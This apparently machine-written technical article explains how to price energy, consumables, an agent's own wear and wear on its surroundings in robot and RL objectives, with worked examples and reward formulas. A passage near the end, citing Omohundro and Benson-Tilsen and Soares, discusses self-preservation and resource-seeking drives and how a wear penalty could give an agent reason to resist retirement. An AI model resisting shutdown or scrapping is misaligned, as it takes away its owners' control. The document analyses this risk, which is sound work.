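# How an agent should weigh energy, consumables, wear on itself and wear on its surroundings

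## The four running costs of an action

A running cost is what an action uses up or wears down, whatever the task is. A warehouse robot that moves a crate across a hall drains its battery, wears its gearboxes a little and scuffs the floor. Software agents (programs that carry out a task through a series of their own choices) have running costs too, though these are easier to overlook. Whoever builds an agent has to decide how much each loss matters compared with finishing the job and with the other losses. Mechanical engineers can estimate many of the losses, but how to trade them off is a question for decision theory and, since many agents now learn their behaviour, for machine learning.

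Four costs cover most cases: energy, consumables, the agent's wear on itself, and its wear on the surroundings.

### What each cost is and who pays it

Energy is the most familiar running cost. Engineers measure it in joules and power, the rate of energy use, in watts, which are joules per second. Power can fall by much more than total energy. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid in a single long run. It drew 43% less mechanical power than the one they compared it with but did only 13% less work per trial, because it stayed on its feet longer. Energy also limits how long a battery-powered machine can work. Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) report in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* that the Unitree Go2, a robot dog, runs for one to four hours on a charge at low speed and then needs one or two hours to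 recharge. For a program, the energy is the electricity used for its computation. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* points out that an agent meant to use little computing power also spends some on searching for a thrifty plan, so its deliberation should be counted too. The operator normally pays for energy soon after it is used.

A consumable is a stock that actions deplete. Physical examples are propellant in a satellite, filters in a vacuum cleaner and cutting inserts in a milling machine, each measured in units of the stock: a kilogram, a filter, an insert. In software, the clearest example is a budget of paid calls to someone else's model. The training program of Fu and colleagues pays for a commercial vision-language model to rate a walking robot's gait from short video clips. It calls the model once every 200,000 training steps, or 50 times in 10 million steps, for about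 85 cents in total. Calling it at every update of the robot's behaviour would take roughly 1,220 calls. The operator pays for consumables too. Whether the stock can be refilled matters a good deal, since a used filter can be replaced for the price of a new one, but using a satellite's last kilogram of propellant may end the mission.

Wear on itself is the loss of remaining life in the agent's own parts, including its battery. It is naturally measured as the fraction of life used, which a replacement price converts into money. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, calculated this cost for a domestic heat pump, whose compressor ages with every start. A new compressor costs about €2,000 and is rated for about 150,000 starts, so each start uses 1/150,000 of its life, or €0.0133. Fifteen starts in a fortnight cost 20 cents. The calculation assumes that every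 start does equal harm, which is surely a simplification, but it allows wear and electricity to be compared in money. The owner pays for the wear all at once, years later, so it is easy to leave out of daily accounts. Software agents cause wear too. The flash drive that holds an agent's logs survives only a limited number of writes, so logging every step ages it faster. If the drive belongs to a cloud provider, whether this counts as wear on the agent or on its surroundings depends on where one draws the agent's boundary.

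Wear on the surroundings is gradual damage to floors, soil, objects or shared services through ordinary operation. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a robot that may dirty a rug by pushing a box over it. A software agent that leaves stale records in a shared database slows every later query a little. This wear is usually measured by the cost of repair, such as cleaning, resurfacing or an afternoon of an administrator's time. Unlike the other three costs, it may be paid by people who did not choose how the agent works, such as a landlord, a farmer or the other users of the database. The operator has a reason to measure the other three because they appear in the operator's own accounts, but may have less reason to measure this one because it may not appear there.

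### Why an agent treats them as free

An agent chooses its actions by a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. Its objective is the function its builders make it maximise or minimise. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trial and error. It receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and its objective is the total reward.

*Reinforcement Learning for Motor Control* (2024), a review, describes a very simple reward for a motor that should turn at a set speed. The reward depends only on the speed error and equals minus its square. Suppose one policy holds the speed with a steady current and another does it by switching the current sharply on and off. If their errors are equal, they score the same. If the switching makes the error even slightly smaller, it scores higher, and training will favour it. When a reward leaves out a running cost,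 any gain on the task, however small, justifies any amount of waste.

The waste can be large. Peri and colleagues trained simulated four-legged and humanoid robots with a method that lowers energy use only in ways that do not affect the task score. They report 64% less energy use than under ordinary training, at comparable performance. They measure energy as the summed torque (turning force) of the motors, so the figure is not a saving in joules, but it suggests that much of the effort under ordinary training did not improve performance. Ahmed and colleagues similarly complain that most studies of learned heating controllers reward comfort and low electricity bills, while the switching that ages the compressor is "rarely measured and almost never optimised".

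The usual remedy is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The weight determines how much the cost matters relative to the rest of the objective, and it can be too high as well as too low. When Peri and colleagues trained a simulated dog to run, a weight of 0.01 on torque produced a good runner, but a weight of 0.1 produced a dog that crawled, because crawling scored higher under the heavier penalty. The same weight of 0.1 worked well for walking. If the penalty is so heavy that every step scores below zero, the best policy is to end the trial early, for instance by falling over. *Transformer Transformer* (2026) prevents this by not letting the reward fall below zero, which is common practice. However, on a step where the torque penalty has already cancelled the whole reward, further torque is not penalized.

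### A typical robot objective

Objectives for walking robots mostly share one form, a weighted sum. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, list the weights for seven legged robots, and they took these rewards over unchanged from work with an earlier training method. For ANYmal, a four-legged robot, the reward at each step includes

$$r = 1.0\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c-v\rVert^2}{0.25}\right) \;-\; 0.00001\,\lVert\tau\rVert^2 \;-\; 0.01\,\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

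Here *c* is the velocity that the user commands and *v* the velocity that the robot achieves, so the first term is the task: it reaches 1 when they match and falls towards 0 as they part. The symbol τ stands for the torques in the joints. In the last term, *a* is the command that the policy sends to the joints, and the penalty grows with the change from one command to the next. (The full sum has further terms, for bobbing, tilting, joint acceleration and so on.)

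Some invented but plausible numbers show the effect of a torque weight of 0.00001. If each of twelve joints exerts 20 newton-metres, the squares add up to 4,800 and the penalty is 0.048, about a twentieth of the reward for perfect tracking. If each exerts 40, the penalty is 0.192. Doubling the torque therefore raises the total reward whenever it improves the tracking reward by more than 0.144, other things being equal. A designer can choose this weight without considering whether that improvement is worth the extra battery charge.

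The weights differ widely between machines. For three Unitree robot dogs, the torque weight is 0.0002, twenty times ANYmal's, and the tracking weight is 1.5. For the Unitree G1, a humanoid, the torque weight is 0.00000015, and the H1, another humanoid, has no torque term. Part of the spread comes from the machines' size, since squared torque is far larger on a heavy robot. But it would be hard to read any of these weights as a price. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) has the same pattern with different weights: 7.0 for tracking the commanded speed, 0.6 for the penalty on changes of command, and 0.0005 for the penalty on torque.

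### What the penalties measure

Torque and change of command are proxies, quantities that a designer measures in place of the cost that matters. *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide in the leggedgym-ex documentation for people who train legged robots, gives energy efficiency as the purpose of the torque penalty and smoothness as the purpose of the change-of-command penalty, so neither is meant to measure wear.

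Even energy often has to be measured by a stand-in. *ECO* (2026), on humanoid walking, counts only the energy of the motors, because friction and heat losses make the whole robot's consumption too hard to measure. Designers also disagree about which stand-in to use. Peri and colleagues chose torque over mechanical power, which is torque times rotational speed. When an arm holds a crate in place, its mechanical power is zero because its joints aren't turning, but its motors still draw current, which is roughly proportional to torque. Peri and colleagues concede that their measure ignores differences between motors and gear ratios. *Dynamic Modeling and Dimensional Optimization of Legged Mechanisms for Construction Robot* (2025) instead multiplies torque by speed and time, so holding still counts as using no energy.

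The proxies used for wear are less direct. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Trajectory Planning for a Robotic Arm in Curtain Wall Installation*, plan the motions of an arm that mounts façade panels, minimising time, energy and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They include jerk on the grounds that gentler motion wears the joints less and lengthens the robot's life. That may well be true, but they neither model wear nor measure it. Standard tools also encourage designers to rely on proxies. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, the shared stock of reward functions in a widely used robot simulator, has penalties for torque, joint speed, acceleration, change of command, contact force and unwanted contacts. It has none for remaining life, and its contact penalties do not distinguish a concrete floor from a parquet one. A designer can add such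 terms, but someone must first supply a model of the damage, whereas the simulator already provides torque readings.

One exception is *Prolonging Tool Life* (2025), which includes an estimate of the tool's remaining life in the robot's reward. It compares this reward with one for the task alone and one that penalises torque. Another is the heat-pump controller of Ahmed and colleagues, which is charged the €0.0133 at each start. More often, work on ageing machines takes the damage as given. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), for example, a network estimates how weak each joint has become, and the policy shifts effort to the healthier ones. This helps a worn robot keep working but does not penalise the policy for causing wear.

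### A crate, in cents

A small example with invented numbers shows how much can hang on one missing term. A robot has to move a crate and can either lift it or drag it. Lifting loads the gearboxes of the arm. Dragging spares them, but it works against friction and scratches the floor. Neither uses any consumables. The costs, in cents:

| | Energy | Wear on itself | Floor damage | Total | Total without the floor |
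|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Drag | 4 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Lifting a crate costs 8 cents less than dragging it when damage to the floor is counted. If the objective leaves out that damage, dragging costs 5 cents and lifting costs 7, so the agent will drag the crates. Over a thousand crates, dragging saves the operator 20 dollars and costs the owner of the floor 100 dollars.

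Including more of the costs in an objective does not always lead to a better decision. If the designer had counted only energy, the robot would have chosen lifting, at 3 against 4 for dragging, and would have been right by luck. Adding the robot's own wear tips the choice towards dragging.

Although valuing floor damage at zero does harm, the figure need not be accurate. The robot lifts if the objective includes floor damage at any figure above 2 cents, so a designer who put it at 3 cents would still get the right behaviour despite being wrong by a factor of more than three.

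### Wear, breakage and side effects

Wear accumulates, so an agent can sensibly add it up and give the total a weight. Sudden breakage is better handled with a limit, even though worn parts break sooner, because a single violent moment can cause it while hardly changing a sum. *Dynamic Modeling and Dimensional Optimization of Legged Mechanisms for Construction Robot* adds up energy over the whole stride but uses peak torque to assess damage to the structure. Builders also tend to set limits to prevent breakage. In *Data-Driven Precision Control of Soft Helicoid Robots* (2026), the experimenters kept the commands to a soft, trunk-like robot continuous while it was learning, because an abrupt movement could have broken it. In *Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design*, Stölzle, Pagliarani and colleagues (2025) treat bruising similarly. They suggest a ceiling on its probability that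 a design must meet before anyone compares its other merits, so that a good score elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it.

Side effects and wear overlap only partly. A side effect is a change to the surroundings that the task did not call for and the objective does not count. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify the harmful ones by severity, frequency and reversibility, among other properties. Breaking a vase is irreversible, for example, while marks on a wall can be painted over. Their examples also include a self-driving car that drives fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians, which wears nothing out. By their criteria, wear on the surroundings is mostly mild and frequent. The scratches under the crate are a side effect as long as the objective omits the floor. Once the objective gives the floor a weight, the scratches are a running cost like the others, and the robot will still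 make them whenever the alternative has a higher total running cost.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also point out that the trade-off is hard when the task and the damage are measured in different units, and here there are at least four: joules, filters, fractions of a gearbox and repair bills. The costs also don't vary independently. In the simulated plans of Liu and colleagues, switching from the fastest motion to the one with the least jerk cut the jerk measure by 60% and the energy measure by 76%. Switching from there to the plan with the least energy saved a further 42% of energy but raised the jerk measure by 22%. So a designer has to decide how to set the weights and what to do when the costs are correlated, perhaps over only part of their range.

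## Putting the four costs on one scale

A weight is easier to defend if it starts from a price. Airlines have long weighed time against fuel in a similar way, using a number called the cost index. Electricity and most consumables already have prices, and although wear has no market price, an engineer can derive a price for it from that of the part.

### The price of wear

The usual method takes what a part costs to replace, *R*, and multiplies it by the fraction of the part's life that an action uses up, Δ*L*:

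$$\text{wear cost of an action} = R \times \Delta L$$

The €0.0133 for each start of the heat pump comes from this formula. *Optimal Regulation Response of Batteries Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms* (2017) applies it to grid batteries, adding up the life lost in each charge-discharge cycle and multiplying the total by the price of new cells.

Suppose a robot's battery costs €800, holds 1 kWh and lasts 2,000 full cycles. Each full cycle delivers 1 kWh and uses 1/2,000 of the battery's life, which is worth €0.40. If electricity costs €0.25 per kWh, the total is €0.65 per kWh before charging losses, so an objective that counts only the electricity bill leaves out more than half the cost.

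A flat price per kilowatt-hour is still crude, because deep discharges wear a battery more per kilowatt-hour than shallow ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets*, describe a small lithium-ion cell that survives more than 50,000 cycles if each one uses a tenth of its capacity, but only 500 if each one empties it. Over its life the cell delivers 35 kWh with the shallow cycles and 3.5 kWh with the full ones, so each kilowatt-hour uses up ten times as much of its life when the cycles are full. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the range of depths into segments and give each its own price, which rises with depth.

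Those two figures would fit wear that grows with the square of the depth of discharge. If the €800 battery wore this way, a full discharge would still cost 40 cents, but the first tenth of a kilowatt-hour would cost 0.4 cents and the last tenth 7.6 cents. The electricity for each tenth costs 2.5 cents. Battery wear would therefore cost less than electricity for a robot that tops up often, but more for one that runs until its battery is empty.

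The formula also works for wear on the surroundings, as long as someone repairs it. If refinishing a hall floor costs €6,000 and the varnish lasts for 200,000 passes, each pass costs 3 cents, whether or not the operator pays for it.

### Where average and marginal cost part

Dividing a replacement cost by a lifetime gives an average cost. Whether to take one more action depends on the marginal cost, the extra cost that action causes, which can differ greatly from the average.

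Suppose an owner will scrap a robot in two years, when the maker stops supporting its software, and its gearboxes have five years of life left. Another hour of wear on the gearboxes then costs the owner nothing, unless it lowers the robot's resale value or precision. The average formula would still charge for that hour, and a robot with that charge in its objective would work more slowly, or turn down jobs, to save gearboxes that will be scrapped before they wear out.

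The maker of a sealed arm with six joints might replace the whole arm, for €6,000, as soon as one joint fails. If the elbow is closest to failing, its remaining life should be priced at the full €6,000, and wear on the other five joints costs nothing as long as they outlast it. A controller that moves load from the elbow to the shoulder can then save money even if total wear goes up. Stölzle and colleagues use a matrix to record, for each pair of modules, whether the failure of one forces the replacement of the other. A modular robot has entries mostly on the diagonal, whereas a permanently bonded one may have them everywhere. They use the matrix to estimate carbon emissions, but it would work equally well for money.

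He, Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Power System Dispatch with Marginal Degradation Cost of Battery Storage*, go further and argue that the replacement cost should not steer the use of a battery at all. They consider a grid operator who wants the best results over the battery's whole life but has to decide period by period. In each period the operator minimises

$$f_t(x_t) + c_t\, d(x_t)$$

where *f* is the cost of running the grid, *d* is the wear on the battery and *c* is the price of wear. He and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the shape of the costs, some series of prices makes these separate decisions add up to the best lifetime plan. The right price is an opportunity cost, meaning what the battery could have saved later with the life it loses now. One part of it is a constant divided by a discount factor, so it rises over time like a debt with interest. The other reflects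 the capacity and efficiency that the battery loses as it ages. What the owner paid for the battery appears in neither, though the price does depend on what it costs to generate power elsewhere in the grid. Their model also includes ageing that goes on while the battery is idle. No action causes that ageing, so no action should be charged for it.

That model follows one battery to the end of its life, but the price of a new battery can still matter to a warehouse that will always need another. Suppose the warehouse wears out an €800 battery every ten years, always replaces it and discounts future spending at 5% a year. One extra cycle brings every later purchase forward by just under two days, so its marginal cost is the interest on those purchases over that time. That cost is €0.31 when the battery is new and €0.51 just before it is replaced, compared with the €0.40 average. The simple formula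 is therefore a fair approximation for a part that wears out through use and that the owner will replace. It can be badly wrong for a part that will become obsolete, fail from age or outlast the parts around it.

### The shadow price of propellant

For a stock that nobody can refill, the purchase price is almost irrelevant. A satellite burns propellant to hold its orbit, to avoid debris and sometimes to move to a new position. Let *S* be the stock, *x*ᵢ the amount that goes to use *i*, and *v*ᵢ the value that this use produces. The operator's problem is

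$$\max \sum_i v_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le S$$

At the best division, the last gram must be worth the same in every use that gets any. If it were worth more in one use than in another, moving a gram across would raise the total. So there is a single number λ with

$$v_i'(x_i) = \lambda \quad \text{for every use with } x_i > 0$$

This number is the shadow price, the value of one more unit of the stock, given the best use of the rest. An operator who knows it can judge each manoeuvre separately by checking whether it is worth more than λ per kilogram. The constant in He and colleagues' battery price is the same kind of multiplier, with remaining battery life as the stock.

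In an invented example, a satellite has 10 kg of propellant left, uses 2 kg a year to hold its orbit and earns €5 million a year, so the propellant will last five years. Each kilogram provides half a year of service, worth €2.5 million, whatever the propellant cost on the ground. A debris-avoidance manoeuvre that burns 0.1 kg therefore costs €250,000. With €25 million of service still to come, the manoeuvre is worth making if it lowers the chance of losing the satellite by more than one percentage point. Discounting reduces the value of propellant today because the lost half-year would come at the end of the mission. At 5% a year, a kilogram is worth about €2 million now and approaches €2.5 million as the end gets closer.

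The shadow price can also fall to zero. If the satellite's electronics will fail in three years, orbit-keeping needs only 6 kg, and the other 4 kg can go to anything useful. Operators seldom know such dates in advance, so the shadow price is an estimate that needs revising whenever the forecast changes.

A fixed budget of paid model calls works the same way. The 50 calls in Fu and colleagues' training run cost less than 2 cents each. But if 50 had been a strict maximum, an early call would have been worth making only if it contributed at least as much to training as the best later call it ruled out.

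### Carbon in place of money

Some designers would rather use a physical unit. Stölzle and colleagues propose the carbon footprint, in kilograms of CO₂ equivalent, and give this formula for the part that arises while a robot works:

$$C^{\text{use}} = \sum_{\nu} \gamma_\nu E_\nu + \sum_{c} \epsilon_c m_c$$

*E* is the energy the robot draws from each source, such as electricity, and γ is the carbon emitted per unit of that energy. *E* includes the energy used for sensing, computing and cooling. For each consumable, such as a lubricant, cleaning agent or disposable skin, *m* is its mass and ε is the carbon emitted per kilogram.

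Separate terms for manufacturing replacement modules and for repairs cover wear on the robot itself. Batteries are both consumables and replaceable modules, so a designer has to take care to count them only once. Stölzle and colleagues then divide the whole footprint by the useful output, such as the number of fruits picked, so that a robot can't improve its score by doing less.

Changing the unit can reverse the ranking of the costs, and with it whether a robot should put saving its battery ahead of saving electricity. Suppose that electricity causes 0.3 kg of carbon emissions per kWh and that making the €800 battery causes 100 kg, or 0.05 kg for each kWh it delivers over its life. Per kWh, battery wear costs 1.6 times as much money as electricity but accounts for only a sixth of the emissions. To avoid a tenth of the wear from one full cycle, it would be worth using up to 0.16 kWh of extra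 electricity if the robot is minimizing money spent, but only about 0.017 kWh if it is minimizing emissions.

Stölzle and colleagues present the single unit as a way to avoid arbitrary weights. It does so among the things the carbon footprint counts, but a designer who minimises carbon alone gives everything else a weight of zero. They acknowledge that the footprint leaves out toxicity, water use and scarce materials, and that a single score covering everything would require value judgements. A scratched floor also has practically no carbon footprint unless somebody resurfaces it, although the people who use the hall may mind the scratch.

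Money has gaps as well, since market prices often leave out harm to third parties. But it is easier to put a price on carbon than to express the other costs in carbon. At €100 per tonne, the 0.35 kg above adds 3.5 cents to the battery's €0.65 per kWh. Money with a charge for carbon seems the better scale for most of these decisions.

### Four rules for choosing

When prices are missing or disputed, a designer may want to see the options before fixing any weights. The relevant options form the Pareto front, where no cost can fall without another rising. *Resource-Performance Trade-off Analysis for Mobile Robot Design* (Lahijanian, Svorenova and colleagues, 2016) computes this front for a robot that can switch its precise positioning system on and off. Switching it off saves energy but makes a collision more likely. The method finds the best achievable combinations of resource use, collision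 risk and chance of reaching the target. The designer picks one, and the software generates a schedule that achieves it.

The front leaves the designer with a choice, and a rule is needed to make it. Suppose a robot has three ways to do a job. The first number is the damage to the floor, *D*, and the second is everything the operator pays, *C*: (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). All three are on the Pareto front. The common rules differ in which they select:

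| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | minimise $C + \lambda D$ | (0, 10) or (10, 0), depending on λ |
| Hard limit | minimise $C$ subject to $D \le \delta$ | (6, 6) if δ is 7 |
| Strict priority | minimise $D$, then $C$ among the ties | (0, 10) |
| Priority with slack | minimise $C$ subject to $D \le D_{\min} + s$ | (6, 6) if *s* is 7 |

#### Weighted sum

No weight λ makes the sum select (6, 6). The three options score 10, 6 + 6λ and 10λ. The middle option scores lower than the first only if λ is below 2/3, and lower than the last only if λ is above 3/2. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe this as a general drawback of weighted sums, which reach only part of the Pareto front, but they also say a weighted sum can be the preferred method when every objective has a monetary value.

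The two statements are consistent. If both numbers are euros, (6, 6) costs 12 and the others cost 10, so the robot loses nothing by never choosing (6, 6). Alternating between (0, 10) and (10, 0) averages (5, 5), which is lower on both costs. The middle option is the right choice only if large amounts of damage are disproportionately bad, for instance because 10 units cut through the varnish and 6 do not. In that case the mistake is pricing the damage at a flat rate. Squaring each cost before adding gives (6, 6) a total of 72 and the others 100, so (6, 6) wins. Minimising the larger of the two costs also selects it. Tercan and Prabhu note that non-linear formulas of this second type can reach the whole front but are harder for a designer to specify.

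Where no market price exists, Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, suggests inferring the weights from behaviour that people accept. If someone is content with the speed at which a machine works, a slight change of speed should make no difference to their weighted total, so the weighted effects on each risk must cancel out:

$$\sum_i w_i \frac{dr_i}{du} = 0$$

Here *u* is the speed, *r* is each risk and *w* is its weight. The crate example allows a cruder inference. If an owner knows all the costs and still wants the robot to lift, the owner must value the damage to the floor at 2 cents or more per crate.

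Such inferences assume that people know what they are accepting. In Bontempi's example, a driver in Naples accepts the driving style of a car trained in the Arizona desert. Bontempi concludes that she implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than the car's designers intended, but it seems at least as likely that she doesn't know the risk. Similarly, an operator who has never looked at the floor may not know what wear they are accepting.

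#### Hard limit

A limit suits harms that nobody wants to trade against other goals, and it can allow for uncertainty. Stölzle and colleagues, for example, cap bruising at 2% and require a design to stay within that cap with a probability of at least 95%. The weakness of a limit is that a slight increase in damage can take an option from no penalty to being ruled out, whatever its other advantages. A limit also gives no answer when no option meets it.

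Xu and colleagues criticise one such limit, a daily cap on the number of cycles a grid battery can run, which is meant to reduce wear. On days when power prices barely move, even one cycle may not earn enough to cover its wear, and the cap does nothing to prevent it. On days with large price swings, three cycles may be worth running, so the cap gives up profit. Putting a price on the wear from each cycle avoids both problems.

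A limit on an average can make the agent alternate between options. If floor damage may average at most 3 per job, the cheapest policy uses (10, 0) for three jobs in ten and (0, 10) for the rest, apparently at random. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that the best policy under such constraints may need to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. The limit also implies a price for floor damage. Raising it from 3 to 4 would save the operator 1 unit per job, so the shadow price is 1. An owner who thinks this price is too low should lower the limit.

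#### Strict priority

Under strict priority, a lower goal matters only when options tie on every goal above it. The theoretical case for it begins with the usual argument for a single number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that someone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of one quantity:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
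- Transitivity: the rankings never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if *p* is better than *q* and *q* is better than *r*, some mixture of *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*.

The continuity axiom guarantees an exchange rate between any two losses. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that the other three axioms still lead to expected utility without continuity, but the utility becomes a list of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary.

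Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to agents that act step by step. They add an axiom called Safety First, which says that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. This violates continuity, because the agent prefers whichever option is more likely to stay safe and considers reward only when those probabilities are equal. Under a standard assumption about discounting, such an agent always has a fixed, deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Agents with limits on averages lack this guarantee because such limits violate independence as well as continuity.

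The proof shows what follows from giving up continuity, but not whether a designer should give it up. The main objection to doing so is that even a trivial gain on the first goal outranks any loss on the goals below it, as Shakerinava and colleagues say. If protecting the floor came first, a robot would drain its whole battery to reduce the chance of one scratch from 10 in a million to 9 in a million. Two plans also hardly ever have exactly the same expected damage, so the second goal would almost never affect the choice.

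They concede that strict priority is appropriate only where goals cannot be traded off, and that such cases "may be less common in practice". Such cases must be rare among running costs. Landlords accept scratched floors in return for rent, so they have an exchange rate between the two, and their preferences satisfy continuity. Strict priority is more plausible for serious injury, though even there most people will accept a small risk to save time, as they do when they drive to work.

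#### Priority with slack

Slack softens the order by letting a higher goal fall short of its best value, by a set amount, so that a lower one can improve. Tercan and Prabhu, who credit the idea to Wray and colleagues (2015), give the example of a traveller who accepts a journey up to 20% longer than the fastest possible. A hard limit would be fixed, at 30 minutes for example, however far the journey. Because slack is measured from the best achievable value, it never rules out every option. Experiments on damage to the surroundings have used slack in this way.

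Slack, the loss an agent may accept at each step, is hard to set because agents choose one step at a time. If the slack is η and the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, the losses can add up to η/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, that is 100η, so a designer who wants to keep the total loss within 20% can allow only 0.2% per step. Tercan and Prabhu report that slacks small enough to guarantee such a limit are generally too tight to express what a user wants. They add that, according to other researchers, looser slacks can still work well in practice, without the guarantee.

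Slack also keeps some of the harshness of strict priority. Within the allowance, the agent gives no weight to the first goal, so it will use up the whole allowance for a trivial gain on the second. Someone who would accept a 20% longer journey to save a lot of battery may not accept one to save a little.

For ordinary wear, a weighted sum avoids most of these problems if its weights reflect the actual harm and increase where harm grows faster than its cause. Limits make more sense for damage that no benefit could justify. Slack is useful when a designer can say how much delay is tolerable but not how much a scratch matters.

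### What an agent should pay for its own wear

If the price on the agent's own wear is too high, the agent will protect itself at the expense of its task and its surroundings. The price should be no higher than the owner's cost of replacing the worn part, including labour and lost working time. Nobody gains by spending €900 to preserve a battery that costs €800 to replace. For a machine that nobody can reach, such as a satellite, the ceiling is the value of the remaining mission. The right price is often below the ceiling, for example when a machine is due for scrapping and has little life worth saving.

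In the crate example, if the robot's own wear is priced above the ceiling, at four times the correct price, lifting appears to cost 19 cents instead of 7, and dragging 18 instead of 15. The robot then drags the crates, even though its objective includes wear on the floor at full price. At seven times the correct price, lifting appears to cost 31 cents and dragging 21, so if moving a crate is worth 20 cents, the robot will leave it where it is.

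A capable agent may have a reason to protect itself even if its objective doesn't penalize damage to it. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most highly capable systems would try to preserve themselves whatever their goal was. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) restates the argument with a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If it predicts that its destruction would mean fewer paperclips, it has an incentive to survive, even though nobody gave survival any value. Omohundro also argued that a system that needs resources for its goal has a reason not to waste them.

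If he is right, the four costs need different treatment in a capable agent that plans far ahead. Such an agent already has reason to save energy, consumables and its own parts, because it will need them later, so a penalty for its wear may count the same loss twice. It has no such reason to avoid wearing down the floor. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a world divided into regions, in which resources from one region allow more actions in others. If the agent's objective doesn't depend on a region, and exploiting that region yields at least as many resources as it uses, exploiting it never makes the agent worse off. They conclude that such an agent will leave a region alone only if its objective assigns value to the state of that region, though one of their examples suggests that even this may not be enough.

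Critics dispute how far this applies to real systems. Mark Waser argues that cooperation is also useful for nearly any goal, so intelligent systems would tend to become ethical. Frank Tipler thinks resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who cite both, reply that agents in their model cooperate only while it gains them more than taking what they want. The model assumes an agent that finds the best possible strategy. A warehouse robot that learned its policy in one-minute trials is far from that, and it has little opportunity to learn the value of surviving until next year. How much it protects itself depends mainly on the penalties its designer chose.

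If the objective penalizes every loss of remaining life, then retiring a robot with half its life left incurs a very large penalty, and an agent able to influence that decision has a reason to resist it. For both kinds of agent, the penalty should therefore cover only wear that the agent's own actions cause in operation, and should not apply when the owner decides to switch the machine off or scrap it.

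In Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround", a robot's self-protection is badly balanced against its task. Asimov's robots obey three laws: they must not harm people, they must obey orders and they must protect themselves, in that order. Shakerinava and colleagues describe these laws as reminiscent of strict priority, but in the story the second and third behave like a weighted sum. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool whose surroundings are dangerous to him. His makers had strengthened the law of self-protection because he was very expensive, and the man who sent him gave the order casually. The danger grows as Speedy approaches, so at a certain distance the two motives cancel out, and he circles the pool for hours. His makers had some reason to give a high weight to damage to such an expensive machine. The more serious mistake was giving the task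 too little weight, since both men would have died without the selenium.

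## When smooth motion saves energy and wear, and when it does not

A designer who has a price for a joule and a price for a worn bearing still needs to know how many joules a motion takes and how much of the bearing's life it uses up. Engineers have fairly simple laws for both. These laws can also test the assumption, behind many robot objectives, that smooth (low-jerk) motion saves energy and reduces wear on the machine. The assumption holds for only some losses, and the duration of a motion often matters more than its smoothness.

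### From motion to cost

An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the current heats the windings in proportion to its square. Petrichenko, Lokstein and colleagues (2024), in *Energy Consumption in Robotics*, write the power that a robot arm draws as

$$p = \tau\omega + k\tau^2 + p_0$$

with the first two terms summed over the joints. The first term, in which ω is rotational speed, is mechanical power. The second is heat, and the third is the constant draw of the electronics. They measured the power of a Franka Emika Panda, a light arm made to work beside people, in eight motionless poses and found *k* = 0.0036 watts per squared newton-metre and *p*₀ = 88 watts. A joint that exerts 40 newton-metres therefore gives off about 6 watts of heat, and one that exerts 80 gives off 23.

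Rolling bearings wear out differently. Each ball that passes over a spot on the ring stresses the steel just below the surface, until a flake breaks off. The standard formula for the life of a ball bearing is

$$L_{10} = \left(\frac{C}{P}\right)^3$$

where *P* is the load, *C* is a load rating that the manufacturer supplies and *L*₁₀ is the number of revolutions, in millions, that 90% of a batch will survive. NSK's *Dynamic Load Ratings and Fatigue Life*, a manufacturer's guide, gives the rule of thumb that half the load makes a ball bearing last eight times as long and a roller bearing ten times.

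Zaretsky (2016), in *Rolling Bearing Life Prediction, Theory, and Application*, traces the formula to Arvid Palmgren, an engineer at the Swedish company SKF, who published an early version in 1924. For loads that vary, Palmgren also proposed adding up the fraction of the bearing's life used at each load. A bearing that would last 100 million revolutions under some load uses a tenth of its life in 10 million revolutions at that load, and it reaches the end of its life when the fractions add up to 1. The damage from a motion is therefore proportional to the cube of the load, summed over revolutions, not seconds.

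The cube is an approximation based on the steels of the 1940s. Zaretsky argues that ball bearings in modern steel follow something closer to a fourth power. For roller bearings the standards use an exponent of 10/3, but an exponent of 5.2 fitted the service records of 64 aircraft gearboxes. Even among 30 or more identical bearings under the same load, the longest-lived may last 20 times as long as the shortest-lived. The formula is better for comparing two motions than for predicting when a particular bearing will fail.

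Gear teeth, shafts and brackets crack after repeated bending. Basquin's law gives the number of cycles *N* that a part survives at a stress of amplitude σ:

$$N = a\,\sigma^{-b}$$

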